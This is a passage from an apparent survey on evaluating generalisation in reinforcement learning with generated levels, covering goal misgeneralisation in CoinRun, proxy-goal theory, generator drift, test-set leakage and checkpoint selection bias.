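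In the easy setting, the two designs performed similarly on the 200 training levels, and the difference appeared mostly on unseen ones. Both still did better on levels they had trained on. (In the hard setting, Trumpp and colleagues trained on 1,000 levels, while the original protocol recommends 500, so "hard Procgen" scores from different papers are not automatically comparable.)

Agents still fail to generalize in some games. The agents that Keshari trained on Heist did no better than random play on held-out levels, and this does not seem specific to that setup. Keshari points out that the original Procgen curve for easy Heist also ends near 2 on held-out levels, close to the score for random play.

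The most recent curve of this kind comes from *Stack more levels* (Arimura, Li and Togelius, 2026), which trained *Super Mario Bros.* agents on up to 50,000 generated levels and tested them on 1,000 others. All the agents earned reward for making progress and for finishing. The "killer" agents also earned it for defeating enemies, and the "collector" agents for picking up coins and power-ups. The table gives the percentage of held-out levels won.

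| Training levels | Runner | Killer | Collector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.1 | 22.2 | 20.2 |
| 1,000 | 46.2 | 54.0 | 53.5 |
| 10,000 | 63.0 | 82.3 | 75.1 |
| 50,000 | 64.8 | 68.0 | 85.5 |

Training on more levels helped a lot up to 10,000. Beyond that, the runner levelled off, the collector kept improving and the killer got worse. All the agents trained for the same total number of steps, so with 50,000 levels they visited each one less often. Arimura and colleagues suggest that fighting enemies may take more practice to learn reliably. If so, the killer got worse because of the limited training budget rather than the variety of levels.

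These win rates use a more lenient criterion than CoinRun's, because an agent had ten attempts at each level and won the level if any of them succeeded. The runner's 64.8% could mean that it wins anywhere from 6.5% of single attempts, if it wins each of those levels only once in ten tries, to 64.8%, if it always wins the levels it can win. Arimura and colleagues give only held-out results for this comparison, so it is also unclear how much of the remaining failure is due to overfitting and how much to Mario's difficulty.

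### The coin that never moved

In CoinRun, the coin always lies at the far right end of the level, so running to the right end earns the same reward as reaching the coin on every level the generator can produce. A policy could therefore learn "run right" as a proxy goal. The deeper network's 98% on new levels is strong evidence that it can get past obstacles it has never met, but the result is equally consistent with a policy that heads for the coin and one that ignores it and runs right.

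Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether agents had learned to reach the coin or the end of the level. They trained agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels with the coin in its usual place at the end, then tested them on levels with the coin at a random accessible spot. The agents still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles competently, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. With so many training levels, a test on fresh seeds from the original generator would probably have shown little or no gap between training and test performance.

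Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation because the policy keeps its abilities but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. They distinguish it from a capability failure, where the agent dies or gets stuck. An agent that falls into a pit and one that runs past the coin both score zero, so average return does not separate the two failures, and the researchers counted them separately.

The coin in training also lay next to a tall wall, so the agents might have learned to run to the wall rather than to run right. To check this, the researchers made the wall permeable. In all 114 episodes where an agent reached the wall, the agent kept going through it, which supports "run right". But the part of the network that predicts future reward made its highest predictions next to the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them.

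The researchers then trained more agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the training levels. Agents ran past the coin much less often when 2% of the levels had randomly placed coins, and larger shares reduced the failure further. With 100,000 training levels, 2% is still about 2,000 levels. The researchers also calculated how often an agent that could not see the coin would miss it, since such an agent would sometimes hit the coin by accident. Even the agents trained without randomly placed coins missed the coin less often than that, which suggests that it had at least some influence on them.

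Other games gave similar results. A simulated mouse that trained in mazes with cheese always in the top right corner still went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. The mouse kept relying on location until the cheese was spread over quite a large region around the corner in training. In another maze, the target in training was a yellow diagonal line. When tested with a red line and a yellow gem, the agent chose the gem 89% of the time.

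Nothing in training determined whether the policy should follow colour or shape, so it seems unfair to call going for the gem a mistake. The same is true of the moved coin, because the training reward fit "run right" as well as "get the coin". I think this objection is correct about the policy, but if the training levels cannot distinguish two goals, a researcher who has tested only on more levels of the same kind still has no basis for saying that the policy learned the intended one.

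### The proxy-goal theorem

Real generators often produce a small fraction of levels where the two goals diverge. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) worked out what happens in this case in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*.

Let R be the true goal and R′ the proxy goal, with returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for R′ is also optimal for R. It is C-distinguishing if at least one policy that is optimal for R′ falls more than C short of the best possible return under R. Suppose that a share α of the training levels and a larger share β of the deployment levels (where the policy will be used) are C-distinguishing, and that all other levels are non-distinguishing. Because training is never perfect, suppose also that it finds a policy whose average return is within ε of the best possible.

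The theorem is that if α ≤ ε, there is a policy π with all three of these properties:

- V_R(π, training) ≥ best possible V_R on the training distribution − ε
- π is optimal for the proxy goal R′ in deployment
- V_R(π, deployment) < best possible V_R in deployment − βC

V_R stands for average return under the true goal. Suppose a policy pursues the proxy perfectly on every level and, wherever the goals diverge, does so in the way that is bad for the true goal. It loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each of the others, so its average loss in training is at most α, which is within the tolerance. In deployment it loses more than C on a share β of the levels. With α = ε = 0.01, β = 1 and C = 0.9, a policy can be within 0.01 of a perfect average return in training and lose more than 0.9 in deployment.

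The theorem shows only that such a policy exists among those that could satisfy the training objective. Whether training finds it depends on which goal is easier for the network to learn.

The same arithmetic applies to a held-out test from the same generator. Suppose that 1% of levels separate the proxy from the true goal. A test of 1,000 fresh levels will contain about ten of them. A policy that fails all ten will score only one percentage point lower than a policy that solves all ten and does equally well elsewhere. If both policies solve about 90% of the other levels, chance variation in which levels the test includes also shifts scores by about one point, so the difference would be easy to miss. If only 0.1% of levels separated the two goals, more than a third of such tests would contain none of them.

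A larger test would reduce the chance variation, but the difference would still be at most one point, which most readers would ignore. Scoring the ten levels separately is much more effective, because a policy that solves 90% of ordinary levels and none of these ten has an obvious problem. Separate scoring only works if somebody knows which feature to look for.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the theory in three small grid games. They varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from one in 100,000 to one in ten, and also included 0% and 100% for comparison. Their main scores come from test levels that are nearly all distinguishing. In the first game, a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in a corner. In the second, the cheese is usually on a dish. In the third, the mouse collects keys to open chests. Most training levels in that game have more chests than keys, while test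 levels have more keys than chests.

In the corner and key games, policies trained with domain randomisation pursued the proxy until about 10% of training levels were distinguishing levels. In the dish game, about 1% was enough to prevent this. Langosco and colleagues needed no more than 2% in CoinRun, so no percentage is generally safe. With 1% distinguishing levels in the corner game, domain randomisation produced the kind of policy in the worked example, which does well on the ordinary mixture of levels and badly on the rare ones.

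The paper also proves a more encouraging theorem about training against an adversary that always picks the levels with the highest regret, which is the best possible return on a level minus the policy's own. If training comes within ε of the lowest regret achievable against this adversary, the resulting policy is within ε of the best possible return under any distribution over the levels available to the adversary, however rare the distinguishing levels were originally. For example, if the policy ignores the cheese, the adversary keeps moving the cheese until the policy stops ignoring it.

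Practical methods only approximate this. UED methods that select high-regret levels, such as robust PLR, generally needed a much smaller share of distinguishing levels to work than domain randomisation did. The most robust combination was ACCEL, which makes small edits to high-regret levels, with an exact calculation of each level's best possible return. It remained robust in all three games whenever the share of distinguishing levels was above zero. With a cruder estimate of the best return, ACCEL did worse than domain randomisation in the key game. If the generator never produces distinguishing levels and the edits cannot create them, the adversary cannot select them.

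### From generated levels to human designs

Another way to look for a generator's regularities is to test on levels that it did not make. Justesen and colleagues wrote generators for four arcade-style games after studying the human-designed levels, and gave each generator a difficulty setting from 0 to 1. They trained agents on generated levels, then tested them on 30 new generated levels of the highest difficulty and on the five human-designed levels for each game.

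Each row below shows the better of the paper's two main training methods for that game. Scores are percentages of the maximum possible. "Progressive" training starts with easy levels and makes them harder whenever the agent wins.

| Game | Training levels | New generated levels | Five human-designed levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frogs | Progressive | 57% | 0% on all five |
| Zelda | Progressive | 66% | 11% to 47% |
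| Boulderdash | Hardest setting | 28% | 10% to 20% |
| Solarfox | Hardest setting | 63% | 45% to 76% |

In Frogs, where the player must cross roads and rivers, the agents won more than half of the generated levels and none of the human-designed ones. In Solarfox, a game about collecting gems under fire, the agent did roughly as well on both, though this result comes from a single training run and the others from four. All of these agents passed the held-out seed test to some degree, but no one could have predicted from that result which of them would transfer to human designs.

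To find out why, the researchers generated 1,000 levels per game, reduced each level to a point on a two-dimensional map and looked at where the human designs fell. The generator missed some features of the human levels. One human Frogs level has a river on the player's starting row, which the generator never produces. In Boulderdash, the human levels leave a fixed amount of open space, while the generated ones look more like caves, and all five human levels lay far from the generated ones on the map.

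But distance on the map did not predict transfer well. The other four human Frogs levels were close to a small cluster of generated ones, yet the agents failed on them, and Justesen and colleagues could not fully explain why. In Boulderdash, where every human level was an outlier, the agents still beat random play. A map like this can help find what a generator never makes, but measuring transfer still requires running the policy.

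### Generators that adapt to the learner

Unlike the generators discussed so far, the generator in UED changes during training, so a policy can start with one distribution of levels and spend most of its training on another. Garcin and colleagues studied this in a Minigrid task designed so that green moss tiles tend to be near the goal and orange lava tiles far from it. The agent sees only the tiles next to it, so the best policy is to explore where there is moss and avoid areas with lava. The grid can also represent levels where this pattern is reversed, and training on those would teach the agent to do the opposite.

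The researchers generated 512 levels that follow the rule for training, and another 2,048 for testing. Domain randomisation, robust PLR and ACCEL generated their own levels from the full range of possible grids, most of which do not follow the rule. The resulting policies had small generalisation gaps, but only because they did badly on both the 512 levels and the 2,048. To detect this kind of drift, Garcin and colleagues propose a second measure, the shift-induced gap:

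shift gap(π) = average return on levels as the method selects them − average return on the original training levels

A large value means that the policy does well on what it is practising and worse on what it was supposed to learn. Calculating the value requires no held-out levels, so developers can monitor it during training.

The paper's own method, DRED, trains a generative model on the 512 levels and uses it to produce new ones that resemble them. It mixes these with the originals, which make up most of the mix early in training. DRED achieved 1.2 times the return of the next best method on the held-out levels. It solved twice as many levels as the next best method in a set of 448 unusual levels that still follow the rule, and three times as many in a set of 216 levels with nine times the area. Starting ACCEL from the 512 levels did not prevent the drift, because its edits soon produced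 levels that no longer resembled them.

Drift can also remove a skill from training altogether. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) examined PAIRED in mazes where some levels require a key. PAIRED rewards its generator for levels that a second agent solves much better than the learner. Both agents train on the same levels, so if neither has learned to use a key, both fail on levels that need one, and the generator gets no reward for making more of them. The learner then did extremely poorly on hand-designed levels that require the key.

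These results seem to recommend the opposite of the coin experiment, since Garcin and colleagues wanted the policy to rely on a regularity of the generator and Langosco and colleagues wanted it to stop relying on one. Garcin and colleagues define the task so that moss leads to the goal, and a policy that follows moss is supposed to fail where moss doesn't indicate where the goal is. The coin's position, however, is an accident of how CoinRun's designers wrote the generator. Statistics of the levels can't distinguish a rule of the task from an accident, so researchers have to say which regularities they expect to hold where the policy will be used.

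### Remedies and their limits

The most direct remedy is a second generator, written independently from a description of the task by someone who has not seen the first one's code. Any accidental regularity then survives only if both programmers introduced it. Human-designed tests can serve the same purpose. *Endless Terminals* (2026) trains language-model agents on automatically generated command-line tasks and tests them on TerminalBench 2.0, which people curated. The gains did transfer, but the agents had no success at all in mathematics, machine learning or model training. *Tmax* (2026) describes the generated tasks as largely about file manipulation, and a held-out sample of them would presumably have had the same emphasis. (Those categories may also just be harder, so the narrow training tasks are not necessarily the cause.)

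However, it is hard to guarantee that a second generator is independent of the first. Two programmers who have played platform games may both put the goal on the right. A second generator also changes many things at once, so, as with Frogs, we can't tell which change caused a failure. Its levels may also be harder for every policy, so the comparison needs reference scores.

Causes are much easier to identify when only one factor changes at a time. The researcher takes a held-out level, alters a single feature and runs the same policy on both versions. Abdel Sadek and colleagues did this with 122 copies of one maze that had the same walls and starting point but different cheese positions. Colouring each position by the policy's score shows where the policy will and will not find the cheese. Policies succeeded across a larger area of the maze when training used better methods or included more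 distinguishing levels.

The change between training and test levels should leave the rest of the task about as difficult as before. A coin on a high ledge may be harder to reach than one at the end of the level, so a lower score alone would not prove that the policy had the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues dealt with this by counting deaths separately from episodes where the agent ran past the coin.

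The main weakness of this approach is that someone has to suspect a factor before testing it. Generating a thousand levels and listing what never varies, such as the position of the goal, and what always occurs together, such as the coin and the wall, helps to find candidates for a test. But the list can include only features that somebody thought to record, and testing every combination becomes impractical when there are many features.

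Researchers should therefore report separate scores for both kinds of test. If a policy does badly on held-out seeds, it has not learned the training distribution, and there is little point in testing what goals it learned. If it does well on those seeds but badly on altered levels, it either depended on something the alteration changed or could not handle the change. A pooled average would hide this failure, just as an average over a thousand levels would hide failure on ten of them. Separate scores also matter for comparing methods, because their ranking can change between random and held-out terrain. The same problem occurs outside generated levels. In LIBERO, a set of robot manipulation tasks, the test tasks repeat the training tasks so closely that a high score is weak evidence of transfer.

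Developers can also easily invalidate a test of this kind by training on the change it introduces. If they learn that their policy runs past moved coins, the natural response is to move some coins in training. This improves the policy, but the test no longer measures transfer to a change the policy has never met. Langosco and colleagues recognise this by exempting their experiment with randomly placed training coins from their zero-shot protocol. A new claim about unfamiliar changes then needs a test with a different change, preferably one that somebody else chooses.

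## Keeping the test set out of training and out of development choices

A leak is any route by which information about the test set reaches the policy or its developers before the final test. Developers who add moved coins to training know that they can no longer use moved coins as a held-out test, but most leaks are harder to notice. For example, a training seed and a test seed may produce the same maze. Leaks can also occur when training and test share no levels. Someone who saves twenty versions of a policy and reports the one with the best test score has used the test set to choose the policy.

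### Repeated seeds and repeated levels

The simplest leak is a test level that the policy has already trained on. If training and test levels are both random draws from one generator, and all levels are equally likely, the expected number of test levels that also occur in training is:

expected overlap = test levels × distinct training levels / possible levels

In the CoinRun experiments, the agent with an unlimited supply of training levels met about 2 million different ones, and Cobbe and colleagues tested it on 10,000 episodes with randomly drawn levels. There are 2^32 seeds, so the expected overlap is 10,000 × 2,000,000 / 4,294,967,296, or about 4.7 levels. They state that this agent encounters no test levels before the test, which is probably false if taken literally, since the chance of no overlap is only about 1%. The overlap hardly matters, though, because even if the agent solved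 all five or so familiar levels and would otherwise have failed them, its score would rise by only 0.05 percentage points. It had also played most of its training levels just once, which left little opportunity to memorise them. For the agents with 16,000 training levels, the expected overlap is 0.04 levels.

This calculation counts seeds, but different seeds can produce identical levels, and in a small grid world they often do. RandomMazes, the maze game from the same paper, draws the side length of each maze uniformly from 3 to 25. There are 192 ways to connect the nine cells of a 3×3 grid without loops and at most 72 ways to place the start and the goal, so there are at most 13,824 different mazes of this size, and fewer if walls take up cells of their own. A training set of 128,000 mazes would include about 5,600 of this size, so at least a third of the 3×3 mazes in a random test set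 would also appear in training.

Overlap between the 3×3 mazes in training and test barely affects the total score in RandomMazes, because only one maze in 23 is that size. But if a generator made only 3×3 mazes, 100,000 random training seeds would cover more than 99.9% of the test mazes even if no test seed appeared in training, so checking only the seeds would miss the overlap.

The remedy is to compare the levels themselves:

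1. Generate each test level and record everything that defines it at the start of an episode, including the layout, the starting position, the goal, any instruction, and invisible settings such as friction.
2. Write this information in a fixed order and compute a hash, a short fingerprint that is the same for identical levels and almost never the same for different ones.
3. Do the same for every training level and look for matches.

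When researchers check whether test levels also appear in training, their claim determines which differences should count. Two levels that differ only in friction look identical in a screenshot, so comparing screenshots would wrongly mark them as duplicates if friction matters to the claim. Comparing hashes can miss real duplicates, because a slight change in background shade gives a copy of the same maze a different hash. If researchers claim that a policy can solve new layouts, they should remove colours and other decoration before comparing levels. They should also decide whether a mirror image is a new layout.

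Researchers who find matches before training starts can remove them from the training set. Removing them from the test set is less satisfactory because small mazes are the most likely to match, so the remaining test set will contain too many large ones. If retraining is too expensive, it is better to keep the full test set and report separate scores for new and repeated levels.

The check for overlap is still needed when the number of possible levels is huge. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) trained an agent called AdA on games in which objects turn into other objects according to rules, some of them hidden. The sampler chooses the number of rules in the chain that leads to the goal uniformly from one to four, so it draws the simplest games much more often than their share of the at least 10^40 possible tasks. The overlap formula would predict practically no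 repeats because it assumes that all tasks are equally likely. To make sure that no game in the 1,000 test tasks was in the training set, the researchers used rejection sampling, discarding any candidate that matched and drawing again. They also set the test tasks in worlds with held-out layouts.

### Generators that can produce the test levels

With UED, the overlap formula no longer applies, because the generator responds to the learner instead of drawing levels at random. If a policy is bad at long corridors and the test set is full of them, a good generator will produce more levels like those in the test set, without anyone intending it.

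One protection is to use test levels that the generator cannot make, as with Jiang's Formula One circuits. This works only if the test levels are really outside the generator's range. *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas, 2026) compares fourteen ways of choosing training terrain for five simulated four-legged robots. It tests the policies on seven families of structured terrain, including stairs, trenches and waves, and states that no method trains on these. However, the eight parameters that define a training terrain also control slopes, stairs, gaps and blocks, so a method that flattened everything except the stairs might get close to one of the test staircases. Methods in this benchmark influence the policy only through the levels they propose, so it would be fairly easy to log every proposal and measure how close it comes to each test terrain.

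When the generator used for training can also make the test levels, researchers have to filter those levels out of training. Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) did this in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* for XLand, a large family of simulated 3D games. A task in XLand combines a world, a game that specifies what earns each player reward, and the policies of the other players. Training tasks change in response to the agent's performance, so without this filter the agent could in principle have received a test task at any time.

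The researchers first generated a test set of 1,678 world-game pairs. The agent plays each pair with seven different co-players, for a total of 11,746 tasks. They then generated a validation set of 2,900 pairs in the same way, but left out every world and game within a certain distance of the test set. They also left out the test co-players, except for one that does nothing and one that acts at random. During training, they checked newly generated tasks for collisions with both sets. They kept another 42 hand-written tasks out of both sets.

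Rejecting levels within a certain distance only makes sense if nearby levels are similar. Stooke and colleagues give some support for this in XLand by proving that two games never differ in exploration difficulty, one of their measures of how demanding a game is, by more than the distance between them. Mazes have no such guarantee, because moving a single wall can close a corridor and force the agent to take a completely different route. Two mazes that differ in one cell may therefore be less alike for the agent than two that differ in twenty.

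A check based on distance can also miss games that are essentially the same. Stooke and colleagues make new games by recolouring the objects in existing ones, for instance by swapping purple and yellow spheres throughout. The new game has the same structure and is equally competitive, but a literal comparison would count it as different. Counting it as different is acceptable if the claim is that the agent can handle new combinations of objects, but not if the claim is about new kinds of game.

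*ASIL* (2026) faced this problem with agents that operate ordinary software. It generated training tasks by rewriting instructions and changing names, labels and file paths. Its filter rejected tasks with the same identifier or source as a test task, tasks with the same target file and very similar wording, and tasks that used image files reserved for the test. All 512 training tasks and 128 validation tasks it selected had passed the filter, but many were in a "warning band" of partial overlap. The paper describes the result as a low-leakage pool and does not claim to have removed the shared templates. This description is fair, because an agent that has learned to rename a layer from "Draft" to "Final" has little left to learn to rename another from "Sketch" to "Print".

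Researchers can keep tasks in a warning band, measure how similar each test task is to its nearest training task, and report the score at several levels of similarity. If an agent solves 80% of the test tasks closest to training and 40% of the most distant ones, its average score depends mostly on how many of each the test set contains. Rejecting every task in the band would avoid this problem but leave a gap in the training distribution around every test level. If the gap is wide enough, the test measures transfer to a different distribution, and the researchers should describe it that way.

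The test set has to exist before training starts, because every training level has to be checked against it before the agent plays it. That includes levels that a method such as ACCEL makes by editing earlier ones, since a series of small edits can turn a level that passes the check into a test level. A log of the rejected levels is also useful. If the generator keeps producing test levels, it is probably generating others in the same region of the level space, and the levels that narrowly pass the check deserve a closer look.

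The generator should also never receive the policy's test scores. If it chose training levels based on which test levels the policy failed, it could steer training towards the test set without reproducing any test level.

### Test situations the agent can reach during training

Suppose a test maze has the same walls and goal as a training maze, but the agent starts in a different corner. Under the usual definition, this is a new context because the starting position is part of the context. But the agent could have reached that corner during training and learned what to do there.

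*The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer, 2023) distinguishes reachable from unreachable generalisation. A state is reachable if some sequence of actions in the training levels has a non-zero probability of leading to it. Reachable generalisation is transfer to test levels whose starting states are all reachable, while unreachable generalisation is transfer to test levels where none of them are. Any state that can follow a reachable state is also reachable, so the agent could have met every state in a reachable test during training.

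The experiment uses a small grid world with four rooms connected by doorways. The agent can turn and walk, but it cannot move the doorways or the goal. The researchers trained DQN agents from 40 starting states and built two test sets of 40 states each. For the reachable set, they changed only the agent's position and direction in each training state. For the unreachable set, they moved the doorways in the reachable states into an arrangement that never occurred in training, so the two sets differ only in their doorways.

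They also varied how long the agents kept exploring. DQN takes some actions at random, and the researchers reduced this randomness over the first 50,000 steps of training in one condition and over all 500,000 in another. They used 100 training seeds. Longer exploration barely changed the training score, but it increased the share of reachable states in which the agent acted optimally and raised the scores on both the reachable and unreachable test sets.

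The agents improved on the reachable set because they had practised in more of the states that the test uses. *Explore-Go* (Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues, 2024) points out that a policy could overfit completely to the reachable states and still get a perfect score on such a test. For example, a table listing the right action for every reachable state would get a perfect score, but it would have no entry for a maze with new doorways.

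The improvement on the unreachable set needs a different explanation, which *Explore-Go* illustrates with a cross-shaped grid. The agent starts at the end of one arm and must walk to the centre. Each of the four training levels has a different starting arm and background colour. An agent that only follows the shortest path sees each colour with a single correct direction, so it can learn to choose its direction by colour. But the agent can also move directly from the end of one arm to the next. An agent that explores will see every arm in every colour, so colour no longer predicts the correct direction.

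The researchers tested agents on a background colour that was not in the training set and that no action could produce. A standard agent did not generalise to the new colour, but an agent that began each training episode with a period of pure exploration did. The test could distinguish the two agents because neither could have reached the colour during training and practised on it.

*Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues, 2024), a later paper by the same group, considers only unreachable test levels for this reason. In its experiments, adding a small share of random moves to a DQN agent's training experience slightly improved performance on unseen levels and left training performance almost unchanged. Two agents with the same training score can therefore have practised in quite different sets of states, and the one that explored more will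 have an advantage on reachable test levels.

Reachable tests are still useful. An agent may never have visited a state that is reachable in principle, and recovering from an unusual position is a valuable skill for a robot. But the results support a claim about familiar levels with new starting positions, and they should be kept separate from results on new levels.

To check reachability, researchers can list what the agent cannot change, such as walls, goals, background and friction, and look for test levels that share all of these with some training level. In CoinRun the layout is fixed within each episode, so a level with a new layout is unreachable. In a small deterministic world, a search program can list every state the agent can reach from the training starts. Worlds that the agent can permanently alter need this more thorough check. For example, if the agent can knock down a wall,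 a test maze that starts out unreachable may turn into a training maze during the episode.

### Choosing the best checkpoint

A checkpoint is a copy of the policy saved during training. Performance can go up and down from one checkpoint to the next, so developers often save many and keep the best. If they choose it by test score, the score they report will be too high, because the top checkpoint's lead is usually due partly to luck.

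The size of the effect is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose there are 20 equally good checkpoints, each with a true success rate of 50%, and developers test each one on 50 independent episodes. The standard deviation of each measured score is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 50), or about 7.1 percentage points. The highest of 20 independent, normally distributed scores lies on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The best checkpoint will therefore appear to succeed about 63% of the time. More generally, for a true success rate p and n episodes per checkpoint:

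expected best score ≈ p + m × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here m grows with the number of checkpoints, from 1.16 for 5 to 1.87 for 20 and 2.51 for 100. The table gives the expected best score when the true success rate is 50%.

| Equally good checkpoints | 50 episodes each | 500 episodes each | 10,000 episodes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 58.2% | 52.6% | 50.6% |
| 20 | 63.2% | 54.2% | 50.9% |
| 100 | 67.7% | 55.6% | 51.3% |

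Neighbouring checkpoints tend to behave alike, so their scores are less independent, which usually reduces the inflation from selecting the highest one. Checkpoints also differ in real quality, so this selection often does find a better policy, but the winning score is a biased estimate of that policy's performance.

In the CoinRun experiments, Cobbe and colleagues reported results for the final agent after a fixed amount of training, and Gilewicz and colleagues did the same for their robots. Fixing the stopping point in advance prevents the choice of checkpoint from inflating the results. But training may happen to end when performance is temporarily low, which makes averaging over several training runs more important.

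Qu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *LaMem-VLA*, trained a vision-language-action model (VLA), a robot policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. For SimplerEnv, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, they trained for 50,000 steps, validated every 2,500 steps, and reported the checkpoint with the best validation performance out of about 20. The reported success rate is 73.9%, from 24 trials on each of four tasks.

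Qu and colleagues do not say whether the validation trials used different scenes from the reported ones, so readers cannot judge whether choosing a checkpoint this way inflated the reported score. If the scenes were different, the selection is harmless. If the reported trials were also used to choose the checkpoint, then the best of 20 equally good checkpoints with roughly these success rates would score about seven points too high. An error of that size would not erase the paper's 16.6-point lead over its own baseline, but it could erase the two-point lead (two successes in 96 trials) over MemoryVLA, the next best method in the comparison.

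The same kind of error can also make a score too low. Gilewicz and colleagues measure robustness by each policy's average success rate on its worst quarter of levels. Suppose a policy has a true success rate of 50% on each of 2,000 levels and plays four episodes per level. By chance, it will succeed once or not at all on some levels. If researchers use the same episodes to pick the worst quarter and to score it, they get 19% instead of 50%. Gilewicz and colleagues avoid this by running every level in two separate passes. They rank the levels by one pass and take the scores from the other, then swap the two. Any result for a policy's hardest levels needs a similar precaution.

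### What a validation set has to look like

A validation set is a third group of levels, separate from training and test, that developers use to make all their choices, including when to stop training, which checkpoint to keep, and which hyperparameters (settings that training does not adjust, such as the learning rate) to use. Once these choices are final, the developers run the policy on the test set and report the result, whatever it is. For example, Furelos-Blanco and colleagues tune on 300 problems that are separate from the 150 hand-designed problems in their test set.

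With a generator, developers can easily create a validation set by reserving another range of seeds. They can also measure how much a past selection inflated a score by retesting the chosen checkpoint, but the retest needs new levels. New episodes on the old levels would remove the luck of particular attempts, but the checkpoint may also have been chosen because it happened to suit those levels, and it would keep that advantage.

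It is hard to decide how closely the validation levels should resemble the test levels when the claim is about a distribution other than the training one. Validation levels from the training distribution give developers no information about the test, but they can lead to poor choices. On the Unitree Go1, one of the robots that Gilewicz and colleagues used, the method with the best score on random terrain solved 64.0% of it and 40.4% of the held-out structured terrain. Another method solved 62.3% of the random terrain and 45.8% of the structured terrain. Developers who chose by random terrain would have picked the first method and scored more than five percentage points lower on the held-out terrain.

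Validating on other examples of the test terrain would avoid that mistake but weaken the claim. Developers who have tuned their method on some staircases can no longer present success on other staircases as transfer to a kind of terrain that played no part in development. A reasonable compromise is to divide the unfamiliar kinds of terrain between validation and testing, for example by tuning on stairs and trenches and testing on waves and blocks. The developers then learn which settings help with unfamiliar terrain in general without using the test kinds in any decision. Stooke and colleagues' rule for XLand applies the same principle within a single family of tasks by keeping validation games and worlds at a distance from the test ones.

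A test set becomes a validation set when researchers use its scores to make development choices, even if its levels stay the same. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* uses 1,000 generated test tasks and 58 hand-written probe tasks, which are easier for people to understand. The researchers ranked agents by their scores on the probe tasks and used the ranking to choose the hyperparameters of their best agent. They also had 100 people play 30 of the probe tasks as a human benchmark. The best agent's scores on those 30 tasks are therefore not fully held-out results, although its scores on the generated tasks can be. The effect may well be small, because the paper reports only minimal hyperparameter tuning. Still, the comparison is between an agent whose settings were chosen using these tasks and people who had played only a separate set of 23 practice tasks.

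The same project also trained a copy of the agent on the test tasks to estimate the highest possible reward on each one, then divided all scores by what this copy achieved. This gives a sensible reference score without leaking the test set, as long as nothing the copy learned is passed on to the agents under evaluation.

### Public test sets and hidden ones

A public test set gradually loses its value even if every research group uses a validation set, because groups read each other's results, keep the ideas that scored well and drop the rest. The calculation for checkpoints also applies to papers. If 100 groups have equally good policies with a true success rate of 50%, and each runs 50 test episodes, the best published result will be about 68%.

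Fresh seeds from a public generator offer partial protection, because nobody can tune a method to levels that do not exist yet. But Procgen's 16 games stay the same, so researchers can still adapt their methods to those games. *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (Mohanty, Kolobov and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2020 competition whose organisers wrote four new games and kept them secret to prevent this.

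Participants could not train on games they had never seen, so they submitted their training code and the organisers ran it. The rules banned submitting trained policies, and the system automatically deleted large files. For the generalisation track, the code could train on 200 levels of each game for 8 million steps, with a limit of two hours on a single graphics processor. The organisers then tested the policy on 1,000 random levels of the same game. This measures both whether the policy transfers to new levels of a game it has trained on and whether the training method transfers to a game that its developers did not know about.

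The best team reached an average normalised score of 0.61 on the generalisation track, compared with 0.20 for the organisers' baseline. However, only four of the 20 games in this average were secret. The secret games' share of the score fell from half in the second round to a fifth in the final, so a team could have won mainly by tuning carefully on the public games. The final score was also the best of three trials, which inflates the results in the same way as choosing the best checkpoint and favours methods whose results vary a lot between training runs. Averaging the three trials would have avoided this without any extra runs.

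Keeping games secret also protects the test less the more often they are used for scoring. One of the four games, *Caterpillar*, made up half of the score in the first round, and all four were used in the second. A team that submits several versions and keeps the one with the best score learns something about the secret games without seeing them. Organisers can limit this by allowing fewer submissions, returning rounded scores, or saving some games for the final.

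The competition required a lot of computation. The organisers evaluated 4,805 submissions and produced more than 172,000 trained checkpoints. The final alone required 1,200 training runs, with ten teams, 20 games and six trials per game. If the two-hour limit applied to each run, the final took up to 2,400 hours of processor time. These demands also affected what the competition could measure. Mohanty and colleagues kept the limit of 8 million steps in the generalisation track for operational reasons, although the usual protocol for 200 levels allows 25 million. A method that generalises well but learns slowly would therefore have done badly.

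The learning competition for GVGAI, a framework with more than 180 simple arcade games, used a much smaller hidden test. Most of the games have five levels each. *Evaluating Generalisation in General Video Game Playing* (Balla, Lucas and Perez-Liebana, 2020) describes the competition. Participants receive two levels of each of three games, and the organisers test their agents on three hidden levels per game. Even the best agents did no better than random play on the hidden levels. This showed that two training levels were not enough for the methods of the time, but it could not show which method was best.

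In earlier competitions, the organisers could not evaluate the top entries, because levels of the same game came in different sizes and the agents' networks accepted only one size. Participants who cannot see the test levels cannot discover such a problem before evaluation, so organisers should publish the exact format of the observations and actions, and an example that covers the full range of sizes.

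Hidden levels also make it harder to understand why an agent failed. In *Missile Command*, one of the games Balla and colleagues studied, the first two levels contain only red missiles, while later levels add faster blue ones. An agent that trains on the first two levels and fails on the others may have failed because it had no chance to learn about blue missiles. Balla and colleagues could investigate this because they had access to all five levels, and they chose new pairs of training levels that better represented each game's features. This was a sensible way to study the effect of training levels, but it relied on knowing the levels they later tested on, so the results are not comparable to those of a competitor without that knowledge.

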